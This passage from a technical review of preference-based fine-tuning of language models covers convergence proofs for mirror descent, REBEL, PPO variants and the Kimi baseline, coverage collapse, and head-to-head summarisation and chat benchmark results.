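where C_max is the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy. In a comparable bound for labels alone, e^(R_max) · R_max² replaces V + R_max². With R_max = 10 and V = 10, these factors are about 2.2 million and 110. This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that label-only methods must do so badly, although Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential is unavoidable on fixed data. The new bound still depends on C_max, so rating gaps don't make up for missing responses.

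The result assumes that the noise is independent of the labels and averages to zero. A reward model trained on those same labels doesn't meet this assumption. It has to learn the gaps from wins and losses, so the exponential problem applies to it too, and its errors carry over to the policy. The proof is more relevant when the ratings add new information, as with the GPT-4 scores in the UltraFeedback dataset, which Viano and colleagues used in their experiments.

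They also propose three methods that combine labels and ratings. ML-RDPO adds the DPO loss to the distillation loss and gives the distillation loss more weight when the ratings are less noisy. RDPO subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the implicit-reward gap inside DPO's logistic loss, and RIPO does the same inside IPO's squared loss. With the right multiple, RDPO's bound depends on the smaller of the error from the ratings and the error of learning from labels alone.

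In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two chat benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons, and reward distillation never did. Viano and colleagues then swapped the ratings of the two responses in up to 30% of the pairs. As they swapped more ratings, RDPO's results worsened quickly when the weight on the ratings was high but hardly changed when it was a quarter as large.

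## Proofs about repeated training on fresh samples

In on-policy training, the policy generates its own training data, and it may stop producing the responses it most needs to learn from. Proofs about on-policy training therefore have to track the policy over many rounds.

### Mirror descent

Most of these proofs start from an idealised procedure called mirror descent. Each round solves the shared objective exactly, with the latest policy π_t as the reference:

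π_(t+1)(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_t(x).

As in REBEL, the new policy becomes the next reference, so T rounds have the same effect as one round with β/T. Many rounds of small updates can therefore reach a policy that training with a fixed reference can reach only when β is tiny.

REBEL carries out mirror descent exactly if every regression has zero error on every pair. In that case, Gao and colleagues show, the average reward never falls, and after T rounds it is within order 1/T of the best possible. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a more precise bound:

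shortfall in reward ≤ β · log(C_base) / T.

C_base is the average number of samples the starting policy needs to produce a best response. It equals the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the starting policy gives a best response to the prompt. In the three-response example, the best response is C, which starts with probability 0.2, so C_base is 5. With β = 1, the rounds go as follows.

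| Rounds | Probability of C | Average reward | Shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.90 | 1.10 | none |
| 1 | 0.471 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.886 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Each round multiplies the best response's probability by the largest factor any response receives, so its probability after rescaling, p_t, can't fall. One can also show that the shortfall after a round, divided by β, is at most the increase in log p_t during that round. Over all T rounds, log p_t can rise by at most log(1/p_0), because a probability can't exceed one. The shortfalls therefore add up to at most β · log(1/p_0). The last shortfall is the smallest, so it is at most β · log(1/p_0) / T.

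The logarithm matters a lot for text. If a policy chose uniformly among the 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens, log(C_base) would be about 1,080. For a pretrained model that produces a best response once in a thousand tries, it is 6.9.

### What REBEL's regret bound requires

No network fits every reward gap exactly, so Gao and colleagues also prove a result that allows for errors. It bounds the regret, which here means the difference in average reward between a comparison policy and the learned one:

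E_π*[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ constant · ( √(1/T) + √(C · ε) ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- π* is any policy one wants to compete with, such as the best one.
- π̂ is one of the policies from the T rounds. The theorem says that a good one exists among them, not that it is the last.
- ε is an upper limit on the mean squared regression error in each round, measured on new prompts. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a source μ, which may be a dataset or the current policy itself.
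- C is the largest value of π*(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all prompts and responses, so it measures how well μ covers the comparison policy.

Allowing for errors slows the guaranteed rate from 1/T to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, reducing the shortfall to 0.01 then takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100. The bound's other term doesn't shrink with more rounds.

Suppose the comparison policy always gives the best response, and μ produces that response once in a thousand tries. Then C is at least 1,000. To keep √(C · ε) below 0.1, ε must be below 0.00001, which means a typical error below about 0.003 reward points.

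Gao and colleagues expect ε to be small because large language models are flexible enough to fit reward differences. If the policy and the reward are both linear in the same d features, each round is an ordinary linear regression and ε is roughly d divided by the number of pairs. But flexibility alone isn't enough, because the assumption concerns new prompts. The policy's log-probabilities would have to predict the reward model's score differences on prompts it hasn't trained on. In effect, the policy would have to become an accurate copy of the reward model, learned from a batch of 512 prompts in the summarisation runs.

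The assumption clearly fails in the chat round with β set to one millionth, where the model could not come close to fitting the regression targets, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about that round.

The same experiment paired the best of five responses with the worst of five. Gao and colleagues justify this in terms of coverage. Best-of-five sampling makes a rare good response up to five times as likely, which lowers C. Worst-of-five sampling can produce every response the current policy can, but the bound then includes an extra factor, which is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under worst-of-five sampling. In the three-response example, the worst of five is response C only if all five are, which happens 0.03% of the time, so the extra factor would be 625.

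If μ is a fixed dataset or a frozen model, C stays the same throughout training. When both responses come from the current policy, as in most of the REBEL experiments, C depends on which responses that policy still produces in later rounds. The theorem assumes this coverage without proof.

### How the best response can disappear

Coverage can get much worse while the reward improves. In a variant of the running example, A still has a probability of 0.5, but its reward is now 0.95. C has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. The remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over a million responses with a reward of zero. Each response has its own logit, and training follows the exact policy gradient, with no sampling noise or KL penalty.

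The average reward at the start is 0.675, so A's advantage is 0.275 and C's is 0.325. But the gradient multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.1375 and C's at only 0.065. A gains probability from both the bad responses and C. Once the bad responses have almost gone, A's advantage is close to zero and C's is about 0.05, but by then C is so rare that its logit hardly moves.

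For very small gradient steps, these equations have an exact solution. C's probability falls from 0.2 to about one in 24,000 before it recovers, while the average reward climbs steadily to about 0.95. At a learning rate of 0.2, C's probability reaches its minimum after nearly two million steps. The size of this minimum depends sharply on the reward gap between A and C. It is one in 17 when the gap is 0.1 and below one in 10^15 when the gap is 0.02.

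*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* calls this coverage collapse and proves a general version. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt in which the starting policy gives a best response at least one time in six. Yet before REINFORCE gets within ε of the best reward and stays there, the expected number of samples needed to see a best response grows to exp(c/√ε) for some constant c, so dividing ε by four doubles the exponent. The number of gradient steps needed to reach the target and stay there grows at least in proportion to that number of samples.

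The same problem is easy to solve without training. If the starting model gives a best response with probability one in six, 25 samples from it include a best response 99% of the time. Supervised training on the best of these samples would also avoid the collapse, because the samples always come from the starting model.

The theorem holds for every strength of KL penalty to the starting model. The penalty favours responses that have become rarer than they were at the start, but only weakly, because the effect grows with the logarithm of the fall. When C in the example has dropped to one in 24,000, a penalty with β = 0.001 raises its effective reward by only 0.0085, much less than the gap of 0.05. With β = 0.01 the increase would be 0.085, enough to stop the fall earlier in this example, but a larger β also keeps the final policy further from the best one. In the paper's harder construction,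 any β small enough to allow the target reward is also too small to prevent the collapse.

A simulation of a similar problem shows a long plateau in reward while the best response is rare. The paper predicts that noise and shared parameters won't remove the effect, but its evidence is a constructed worst case rather than a measurement on a language model. The collapse in the example also requires a nearly-as-good response that starts out more common than the best one. That seems plausible for chat and summarisation, where many answers are nearly as good as the best. When answers are either right or wrong, every correct answer counts as a best response, so no almost-correct answer can displace them.

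### Why resetting the reference helps

With a fixed reference, β must be of order ε for the policy to get within ε of the best reward. Resetting the reference each round lets β stay about as large as the range of the rewards, because each round only has to make a small improvement. The target for each round is then close to the current policy, and an exact update never lowers the probability of the best response.

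In the variant with A at 0.95, exact mirror descent with β = 1 raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.254 in the first round. Each later round multiplies the odds of C against A by e^0.05, or about 1.05, and C reaches 0.9 after 62 rounds. Every round takes many gradient steps, but no round has to recover a response whose probability has fallen close to zero.

Real training only approximates each target, and errors can build up. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* therefore proves that the argument survives small errors. Suppose that in each of T rounds, the KL divergence from the new policy to its exact target is at most

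1 / (64 · C_base · T² · log(e·T)).

Then the final shortfall is at most β · log(2 · C_base)/T. For most prompts, every policy during training also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model.

This tolerance is extremely strict. With C_base = 5, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, the theorem requires 231 rounds, each within a KL divergence of about 9 × 10⁻⁹ of its target. The guarantee about best responses then holds for at least 80% of prompts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may tolerate much larger errors. Still, the paper advises solving each round accurately and contrasts this with the common practice of taking one to four gradient steps per batch.

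C_base can also be less favourable than it sounds, because a single hard prompt can dominate it. Suppose a model gives a best response 20% of the time on each of 999 prompts and once in a million tries on one other prompt. The 999 easier prompts together contribute about 5 to C_base, and the hard one contributes 1,000. The paper partly addresses this with a further theorem that compares the final policy with any chosen policy, which need not solve the hardest prompts.

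### Guarantees for particular algorithms

An algorithm is coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with C_base, 1/ε and the complexity of the set of policies. The main proofs use softmax-linear policies, which compute each response's logit as a weighted sum of d fixed features. Training changes only the weights, which resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a network. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features.

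The paper proves the property for three simplified algorithms, all of which reset their reference every round. PPO-NoClip takes several gradient steps on one batch, using PPO's probability ratios without clipping and an explicit KL penalty towards the policy that generated the batch. On-policy REBEL fits the pairwise squared loss to two responses from the latest policy. KimiPO fits the Kimi loss with its mean-reward baseline. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. B is a bound on the size of the rewards, computed from the features and weights.

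| Algorithm | β | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | B | C_base · B³ / ε³ | d · C_base · B³ / ε³ |
| On-policy REBEL | 2B / log(2 · C_base) | C_base · B³ / ε³ | C_base · B³ / ε³ |
| KimiPO | C_base^(1/4) · B^(3/2) / √ε | C_base^(5/4) · B^(7/2) / ε^(7/2) | d · C_base^(5/4) · B^(7/2) / ε^(7/2) |

The regret theorem assumes that the current policy covers the best one. The result for on-policy REBEL proves that it continues to do so. The optimisation in each round is also easy, because for a softmax-linear policy the squared loss is a convex quadratic, minimised exactly at the mirror descent target.

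PPO-NoClip has the same target, but its objective is well-behaved only near the reference. The KL penalty keeps training in that region, which is not small. With β = B, the proof limits the probability ratio between the policy and its reference to e^8, or about 3,000, which is a large constant to leave implicit in a bound. The paper shows that a version drawing a new batch at every gradient step has a similar guarantee but still needs the strong KL penalty.

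KimiPO needs a larger β because the mean-reward baseline introduces a bias, which shrinks as 1/β⁴. For C_base = 5, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a β of about 15, so training needs about 15 times as many rounds as with β = 1. Replacing the mean with an estimate of the exact normaliser allows β = B again. The number of gradient steps then grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε^(7/2), but the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, because estimating the normaliser takes about 1/ε responses per prompt.

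A fourth algorithm, PPO-Lite, adds clipping to the KL penalty. Clipping limits how much any one response can contribute to the estimated objective. This limit gives a bound on the number of samples for any set of policies that contains the round's target, not just softmax-linear ones. The proof assumes that some optimiser solves each round accurately, so it doesn't bound the number of gradient steps.

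In this result, β determines the clip range. If rewards lie between −R and R, the range runs from e^(−2R/β) to e^(2R/β), just wide enough to leave the round's target unclipped. With β = R, that is 0.14 to 7.4. PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 would require a β of about 11R. The theorem doesn't cover a tight clip range combined with a weak KL penalty or none. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is still an open question.

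These proofs omit several features of real systems. They assume that log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, which is not true of a full network because its features change during training. They give each response a single reward, which leaves out the value network and token-level credit of standard PPO. The PPO variants use raw rewards instead of advantages. KimiPO uses plain gradient descent instead of the Muon optimiser used for Kimi K2, and it estimates the baseline from separate responses. For long responses, the ratio between two policies' probabilities can also be far larger than the proofs allow.

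### The Kimi baseline as an extra penalty

Where *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* sees a bias in the mean-reward baseline, Xu and colleagues find a benefit. In full, their χ² result is that, with unlimited samples, each round of the Kimi method maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ/(2β)) · χ²(π ‖ π_t).

The χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in probability, penalises large increases much more heavily than the KL divergence. If a response with probability 0.001 becomes a hundred times as likely, it adds 9.8 to the χ² divergence and only 0.46 to the KL divergence.

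The requirement that the new probabilities sum to one determines λ, so λ depends on the rewards and on β. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, λ is about β · p · (1 − p) for small β. The weight on the χ² term then approaches p · (1 − p)/2 as β approaches zero. The method therefore keeps some regularisation even when its nominal KL penalty is almost zero.

Solving the equations for β = 0.05 shows how strongly one update depends on the success rate.

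| Success rate before the update | After a Kimi update | After an exact mirror descent update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

For small β, the Kimi update multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by roughly e^(−p/β), while the exact update multiplies it by roughly e^(−1/β)/p. The Kimi update therefore changes the policy much less when the success rate p is low.

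This caution protects the policy from errors in its targets when samples are few, though it would only slow training down if samples were unlimited. Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall after each round by two parts, the shortfall that an ideal update would leave and an error that depends on the number of samples. The exact update makes the first part smaller. But estimating its normaliser reliably takes about 1/p responses per prompt, where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt. A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore needs about 100 responses, and if only 16 are sampled, all of them are wrong 85% of the time. With fewer than about 1/p responses, the bound on the error in the estimated targets is much larger for the normaliser than for the mean.

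Their simulations with β = 0.05 and success rates from 1% to 20% agree with this, and in their mathematics training runs, the version with the estimated normaliser was unstable. The proofs assume that the set of policies is finite, contains the ideal update and allows only bounded changes in log-probability.

The two papers are compatible. KimiPO has a worse bound than the normaliser version on gradient steps but a better one on samples, as one would expect if the mean baseline gives up speed for robustness. The extra penalty resembles the one in χPO, but in the Kimi method it arises from an approximation and adapts to each prompt.

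### Regression that allows for shifted data

The guarantees so far assume that the prompts and rewards used in training match those that matter later. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) instead modifies REBEL so that each round minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the sampled one. The paper covers Wasserstein distance, KL divergence and χ² divergence as measures of that distance.

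For all three, the squared error in the policy's d parameters is at most of order √(d/n) with n samples per round. For Wasserstein distance and KL divergence, a sharper proof gives d/n, and Sahu and Wells conjecture the same for χ². With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 samples, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Non-robust methods also achieve the faster rate. The constants can be large, though, and the one for KL contains an exponential.

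These results measure the distance to the best robust policy for a single round, not the reward after many rounds. They also assume linear rewards, log-linear policies and good coverage in every round. Good coverage means that the feature differences between two sampled responses vary enough in every direction. This condition becomes hard to meet as training succeeds. If a policy gives one response to a prompt 99.9% of the time, two samples are identical 99.8% of the time, and identical responses have no feature difference. Coverage collapse would break the assumption for the same reason.

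### The loss or the moving reference

A policy-gradient method and two regression methods are all guaranteed to preserve coverage if they reset the reference and penalise movement away from it. PPO-NoClip and on-policy REBEL have the same bound on gradient steps. If reward regression keeps a fixed reference, as in online RPO with the squared loss, coverage can collapse. The pairwise squared loss on fresh responses follows the KL-regularised policy gradient, so in the constructed problem its updates would match REINFORCE's at a comparable learning rate, and coverage would collapse in the same way.

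The theory therefore supports strong regularisation towards a moving reference more than it supports the regression loss. The squared loss does have some advantages. It needs no probability ratios to reuse a batch, and it is convex for softmax-linear policies, though not for a full network. On-policy REBEL's sample bound also depends only logarithmically on the number of features, whereas PPO-NoClip's grows linearly. But both are upper bounds from particular proofs, so they don't show that PPO-NoClip needs more samples.

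A moving reference also has a drawback when the reward is a learned model of human preferences. The theorems measure success by r, and repeated resets let the policy move towards whatever r scores highest, including responses the reward model overrates. REBEL's inner penalty on distance from the initial model counters this in the summarisation runs. But that penalty depends on the current policy, so the reward changes from round to round, while the convergence proofs assume a fixed reward. The guarantees therefore apply best when the reward is reliable, as with automatic checks of correct answers. Preference training still needs some anchor to the starting model, and these theorems don't establish how strong it should be.

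## Head-to-head experiments on summarisation and chat

The proofs don't show how the two methods compare in practice, when the reward model is imperfect and training lasts a day or two. Much of the experimental evidence comes from one small task, summarising Reddit posts.

### The TL;DR task

Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The TL;DR dataset pairs about 117,000 training posts with such summaries. It also includes about 93,000 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post. Summaries are usually limited to 53 tokens, so a run takes little compute by the standards of language models.

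A stronger language model reads the post, the human summary and the policy's summary, and judges which summary is better. The win rate is the share of posts on which it prefers the policy's summary. Gao and colleagues ask GPT-4 which summary better covers the important points without irrelevant detail, and have it write a one-sentence comparison before it answers. A win rate above 50% is less impressive than it sounds, because the human summaries are casually written. In one example from the REBEL paper, GPT-4 rejects the human summary as "too brief and rather disjointed".

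### REBEL and PPO on summaries

Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, each with a reward model of the same size as the policy. They averaged results over three random seeds and used GPT-4 as the judge on 600 test posts. DPO learned from the human comparisons. Iterative DPO has the same set-up as REBEL, with fresh pairs and a moving reference, but uses only which response scored higher, not the size of the difference.

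| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% | – | 28.2% | – | 45.2% |
| DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 | – |
| REINFORCE | – | – | – | – | 70.7% |
| RLOO, two samples | – | – | – | – | 74.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | – | – | 77.9% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 | 77.6% |
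| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 | 78.1% |

REBEL's win rate is 3.4 points higher than PPO's at 1.4 billion parameters and 2.8 points higher at 2.8 billion. Variation between seeds gives each gap a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, although there were only three seeds. The choice of posts adds further error, about two points for a win rate measured on 600 posts.

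REBEL also moved further from the starting model than PPO did. Policies can often gain reward this way, so part of REBEL's lead may come from a looser constraint rather than a better loss. When Gao and colleagues tracked both methods through training at 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL reached higher rewards at higher KL, but the two methods ended with similar values of both.

The reward score is a poor guide to quality here. At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO's summaries scored slightly higher than PPO's on the reward model (2.40 against 2.37), but DPO's win rate was almost 14 points lower. DPO's KL divergence was also more than twice as large, which suggests reward over-optimisation.

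The choice of β matters more than the choice between REBEL and PPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL's win rate was 55.5% with β = 3.3, 59.9% with 1.4, 70.2% with 1 and 62.5% with 0.5. Only β = 1 beat PPO's 67.4%. Gao and colleagues took their PPO code from Huang and colleagues' reimplementation and report no similar sweep for it, so the table compares the best of four REBEL settings with a single PPO setting. That PPO setting used λ = 0.95, but Ahmadian and colleagues got more reward on dialogue with λ = 1.

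In the sweep, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduced the final KL divergence from 29.0 to 16.9, even though a weaker penalty in each round should let the policy move further. Either training didn't get close to the optimum for at least one setting, or single runs vary a lot.

The evidence is weaker at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues copied the PPO figure from Huang and colleagues, and the RLOO and REINFORCE figures from Ahmadian and colleagues. REBEL leads PPO and four-sample RLOO by at most half a point, while its own results varied by 1.7 points between seeds. Figures from different papers can differ by much more. For DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with β = 0.05 and GPT-4 judging 600 posts, Gao and colleagues report 53.7%, but Song and colleagues report 44.4%.

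REBEL's lead of nearly four points over two-sample RLOO comes from the same kind of comparison between papers. The two methods' first steps on a fresh batch agree on average, so any real difference would have to come from REBEL's later passes over the same batch.

The best-controlled comparison in the table is between REBEL and iterative DPO, because Gao and colleagues ran both on the same kind of data. REBEL leads by 7.9 and 7.1 points, which suggests that the size of the reward gap is useful. But they used a β of 0.05 for iterative DPO and reported no search over other values, so this comparison isn't fully controlled either.

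### Regression on responses written in advance

Value-based calibration fits scaled reward gaps between responses that the fine-tuned model generates before training. Mao and colleagues tested it with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, a dataset of about 170,000 conversations. They sampled 16 summaries per post and eight replies per dialogue. They trained DPO on the same responses, ranked by the same reward model.

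| Comparison | Judge | Wins and losses, dialogue | Wins and losses, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against PPO | Public reward model | 77.8% to 22.2% | 78.4% to 21.6% |
| Against DPO | Public reward model | 58.7% to 41.3% | 56.4% to 43.6% |
| Against DPO | Two human annotators | 37.5% to 30.5% | 45.5% to 28.5% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Human annotators also favoured the method, but they compared responses to only 100 prompts. The difference between wins and losses therefore has a standard error of at least six points, so the human result supports a gain on summaries but provides little evidence about dialogue.

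Mao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on dialogue to their reward model, which predicted 67.8% of human choices on dialogue and 73.3% on TL;DR. This explanation makes sense for a method that copies reward gaps, but two datasets can't establish the pattern. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the squared loss, because the method rescales the gaps and reweights the pairs as well.

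The advantage also held when the models, trained on Reddit posts, summarised CNN and *Daily Mail* stories without further training. Value-based calibration beat PPO 70.2% of the time, lost 17.3% and tied the rest. Against DPO, it won 54.3% of the time and lost 37.8%.

The wide margin over PPO is less convincing than it looks. Mao and colleagues gave PPO only the best of 8 or 16 sampled responses and partly attribute its poor results to an inability to learn from the worse ones, but standard PPO does learn from worse responses, through negative advantages. PPO also did worse than DPO on TL;DR in their experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues found PPO 14 points ahead of DPO at the same model size. The two studies also trained their DPO baselines differently, one on fresh responses scored by a reward model and the other on the original human comparisons.

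### REBEL on chat

Chat has no reference answer comparable to a human summary, so researchers rely on general benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 single-turn instructions. A language model compares each response with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and these judgements are used to calculate a win rate. Because language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the rate would be if both answers were equally long. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversation with 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten.

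Gao and colleagues ran two chat experiments, neither of which included PPO. The first started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and compared REBEL with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), the squared-loss method of Zhu and colleagues.

| Model | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 7.69 | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| APA | 7.43 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
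| REBEL | 8.06 | 17.3% | 12.8% |

REBEL scores higher than APA on MT-Bench and on the length-controlled win rate, but APA has the higher raw win rate. Both methods are forms of regression, so the result is only weak evidence on whether regression works better than policy gradients. Gao and colleagues evaluated a released APA model, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, instead of training their own. Its developers had used the same base model, reward model and prompts as REBEL.

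The second experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. In each round, REBEL paired the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. DPO trained for one pass on the same pairs that REBEL used in its first round. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a set of difficult user prompts.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
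|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.6% | 8.10 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 8.11 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, one round | 48.3% | 41.8% | 8.13 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, two rounds | 50.0% | 48.5% | 8.07 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, three rounds | 49.7% | 48.1% | 8.01 | 30.0 |

(The introduction to the REBEL paper gives a length-controlled win rate of 30.1%, which matches none of these rows.)

After one round, REBEL leads DPO by 3.4 points on the length-controlled measure and by almost nothing on the other three. β was set to one millionth, which made that round barely a regression. The 3.4-point lead is therefore better evidence for using the size of the reward gaps than for fitting them with a squared loss.

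The training data made a much larger difference. Gao and colleagues cite a length-controlled win rate of about 28% for DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original preference pairs. Replacing those pairs with the model's own responses, ranked by the reward model, raised the win rate to 44.9%, a gain about five times as large as REBEL's lead.

Further rounds of training barely helped. The second round raised the raw win rate by almost seven points but the length-controlled win rate by only 1.7, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. The Arena-Hard score fell by four points, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts and propose a larger, more varied set. Reward over-optimisation is another possible cause, because this experiment had no penalty on distance from the initial model and each round changed the reference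 model.

### PPO against weighted fine-tuning

These 2024 experiments used PPO and DPO as the main baselines. Newer ones add GRPO and often get rewards from a language model. He et al. (2025) did this for *Direct Advantage Regression* (DAR), the weighted fine-tuning method. They trained Qwen2-7B on TL;DR and on separate helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue datasets. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored each response from 1 to 10, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

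*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the method again under the name Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). It derives the method from an objective with two KL penalties, one towards the initial model and one towards the latest policy. The weights are the same as in the 2025 paper after renaming the coefficients. DAR's reported win rates on TL;DR and harmlessness are also the same, but the baselines changed.

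| Method | TL;DR, 2025 paper | TL;DR, 2026 paper | Helpfulness, 2025 paper | Helpfulness, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 80.6% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 77.6% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| GRPO | – | 83.0% | – | 86.9% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 78.5% | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Online IPO | 76.3% | 76.3% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 98.3% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

PPO scored seven to eight points higher in the later paper than in the earlier one, although both used the same base model, source of rewards and judge. IPO scored more than eight points higher on helpfulness. Differences in implementation and tuning can therefore change scores by more than the reported gaps between methods, including REBEL's lead over PPO.

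DAR's 98% on TL;DR may be partly due to GPT-4-Turbo preferring fuller summaries. In the 2025 paper, DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters, compared with 162 for RLOO and 146 for PPO. Repeated fine-tuning on the best of several samples reached 98.1% with summaries of 409 characters.

The 2026 paper repeats the comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards from a different model and GPT-5.1 as the judge. On TL;DR, DAR's win rate was 80.1%, compared with 68.8% for RLOO, 68.3% for GRPO and 60.7% for PPO. RLOO came within two points of DAR on helpfulness, but DAR still had the highest average over the three tasks, at 82.6%. PPO had the lowest, at 65.0%.

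He and colleagues found PPO sensitive to its settings and uncompetitive in early trials. They searched five values of β for PPO, compared with four values of β and five values of the balance between the two penalties for DAR. The learning rate and the number of passes over each batch can matter too, and one of their own experiments suggests that they did. Two PPO variants that add a penalty towards the latest policy won 88.4% and 90.4% of helpfulness comparisons with the starting model, while ordinary PPO won 80.9%. (The judge here was the model that supplied the training rewards, although it rated ordinary PPO about the same as GPT-4-Turbo did.)

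He and colleagues attribute the improvement to the second penalty. But the variants also had three times the learning rate and, in at least one of them, a single pass over each batch instead of four. Their penalty towards the initial model was also weaker, with effective coefficients of 0.006 and 0.009, compared with 0.03 for PPO. Any of these changes could have helped. Whatever the cause, a policy-gradient method closed most of the gap with DAR.

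DAR still needed a penalty for distance from the initial model. When He and colleagues removed it, responses became needlessly long, and 8% ran on without an end-of-text token. They also plot reward against KL divergence and find that DAR has higher reward at every level of divergence. However, the plot doesn't measure divergence the same way for all methods. For DAR it uses a mixture that puts 90% of the weight on distance from the latest policy, which is naturally small, while for the other methods it uses only distance from the initial model.

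A further test keeps the two-penalty objective but replaces weighted fine-tuning with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE version's reward collapsed during training, and He and colleagues attribute DAR's stability to its regression form. However, they ran REINFORCE with the coefficients chosen for DAR and without DAR's cap on the weights. REINFORCE might also have been stable with settings tuned for it.

The differences on the standard chat benchmarks are small. The 2026 paper reports MT-Bench scores of 8.54 for DAR, 8.43 for GRPO and 8.41 for RLOO, using a reward model trained on human preferences. In the 2025 paper, DAR scored 8.53 and RLOO 8.50. Even the untrained model's score differs between the papers, at 8.40 and 8.33, so a gap of a tenth of a point is weak evidence. Neither experiment includes PPO.

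The only squared loss in the two papers is online IPO, which doesn't test reward regression because its target is the same for every pair. It averaged 83.1% over the three tasks in the 2026 paper, close to RLOO's 83.5% and ahead of PPO's 78.8%. These figures are only loosely comparable, because IPO learned from preference labels over five passes through the prompts, while the policy-gradient methods learned from scores over one or two.

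### Reward distillation on chat

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, September 2026) does include reward distillation itself as a baseline. Its own method first trains a separate preference model on the existing comparisons. For each pair, this model estimates the probability that the preferred response would win. The method mixes that soft label with the human label and trains the policy on the result with a cross-entropy loss. Apart from the human label, this is the KL version of RPO, with probabilities in place of raw reward gaps.

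The chat experiments compared several offline methods on UltraFeedback, starting from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned on a chat dataset. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on MT-Bench.

| Method | AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 8.4% | 4.8 | 6.2% | 5.2 |
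| DPO | 15.1% | 5.9 | 18.2% | 6.5 |
| IPO | 11.8% | 5.5 | 14.4% | 6.5 |
| Reward distillation | 16.6% | 5.5 | 17.3% | 6.4 |
| Preference distillation | 17.6% | 5.9 | 19.3% | 6.5 |

Reward distillation finished 1.5 points ahead of DPO on one model and 0.9 behind on the other, and it scored lower on MT-Bench with both. Fitting reward gaps with a squared loss therefore made no consistent difference on clean chat data. Soft labels did slightly better on AlpacaEval. The win rates are far below those in the REBEL experiment, mainly because Zhang and colleagues started from weaker models.

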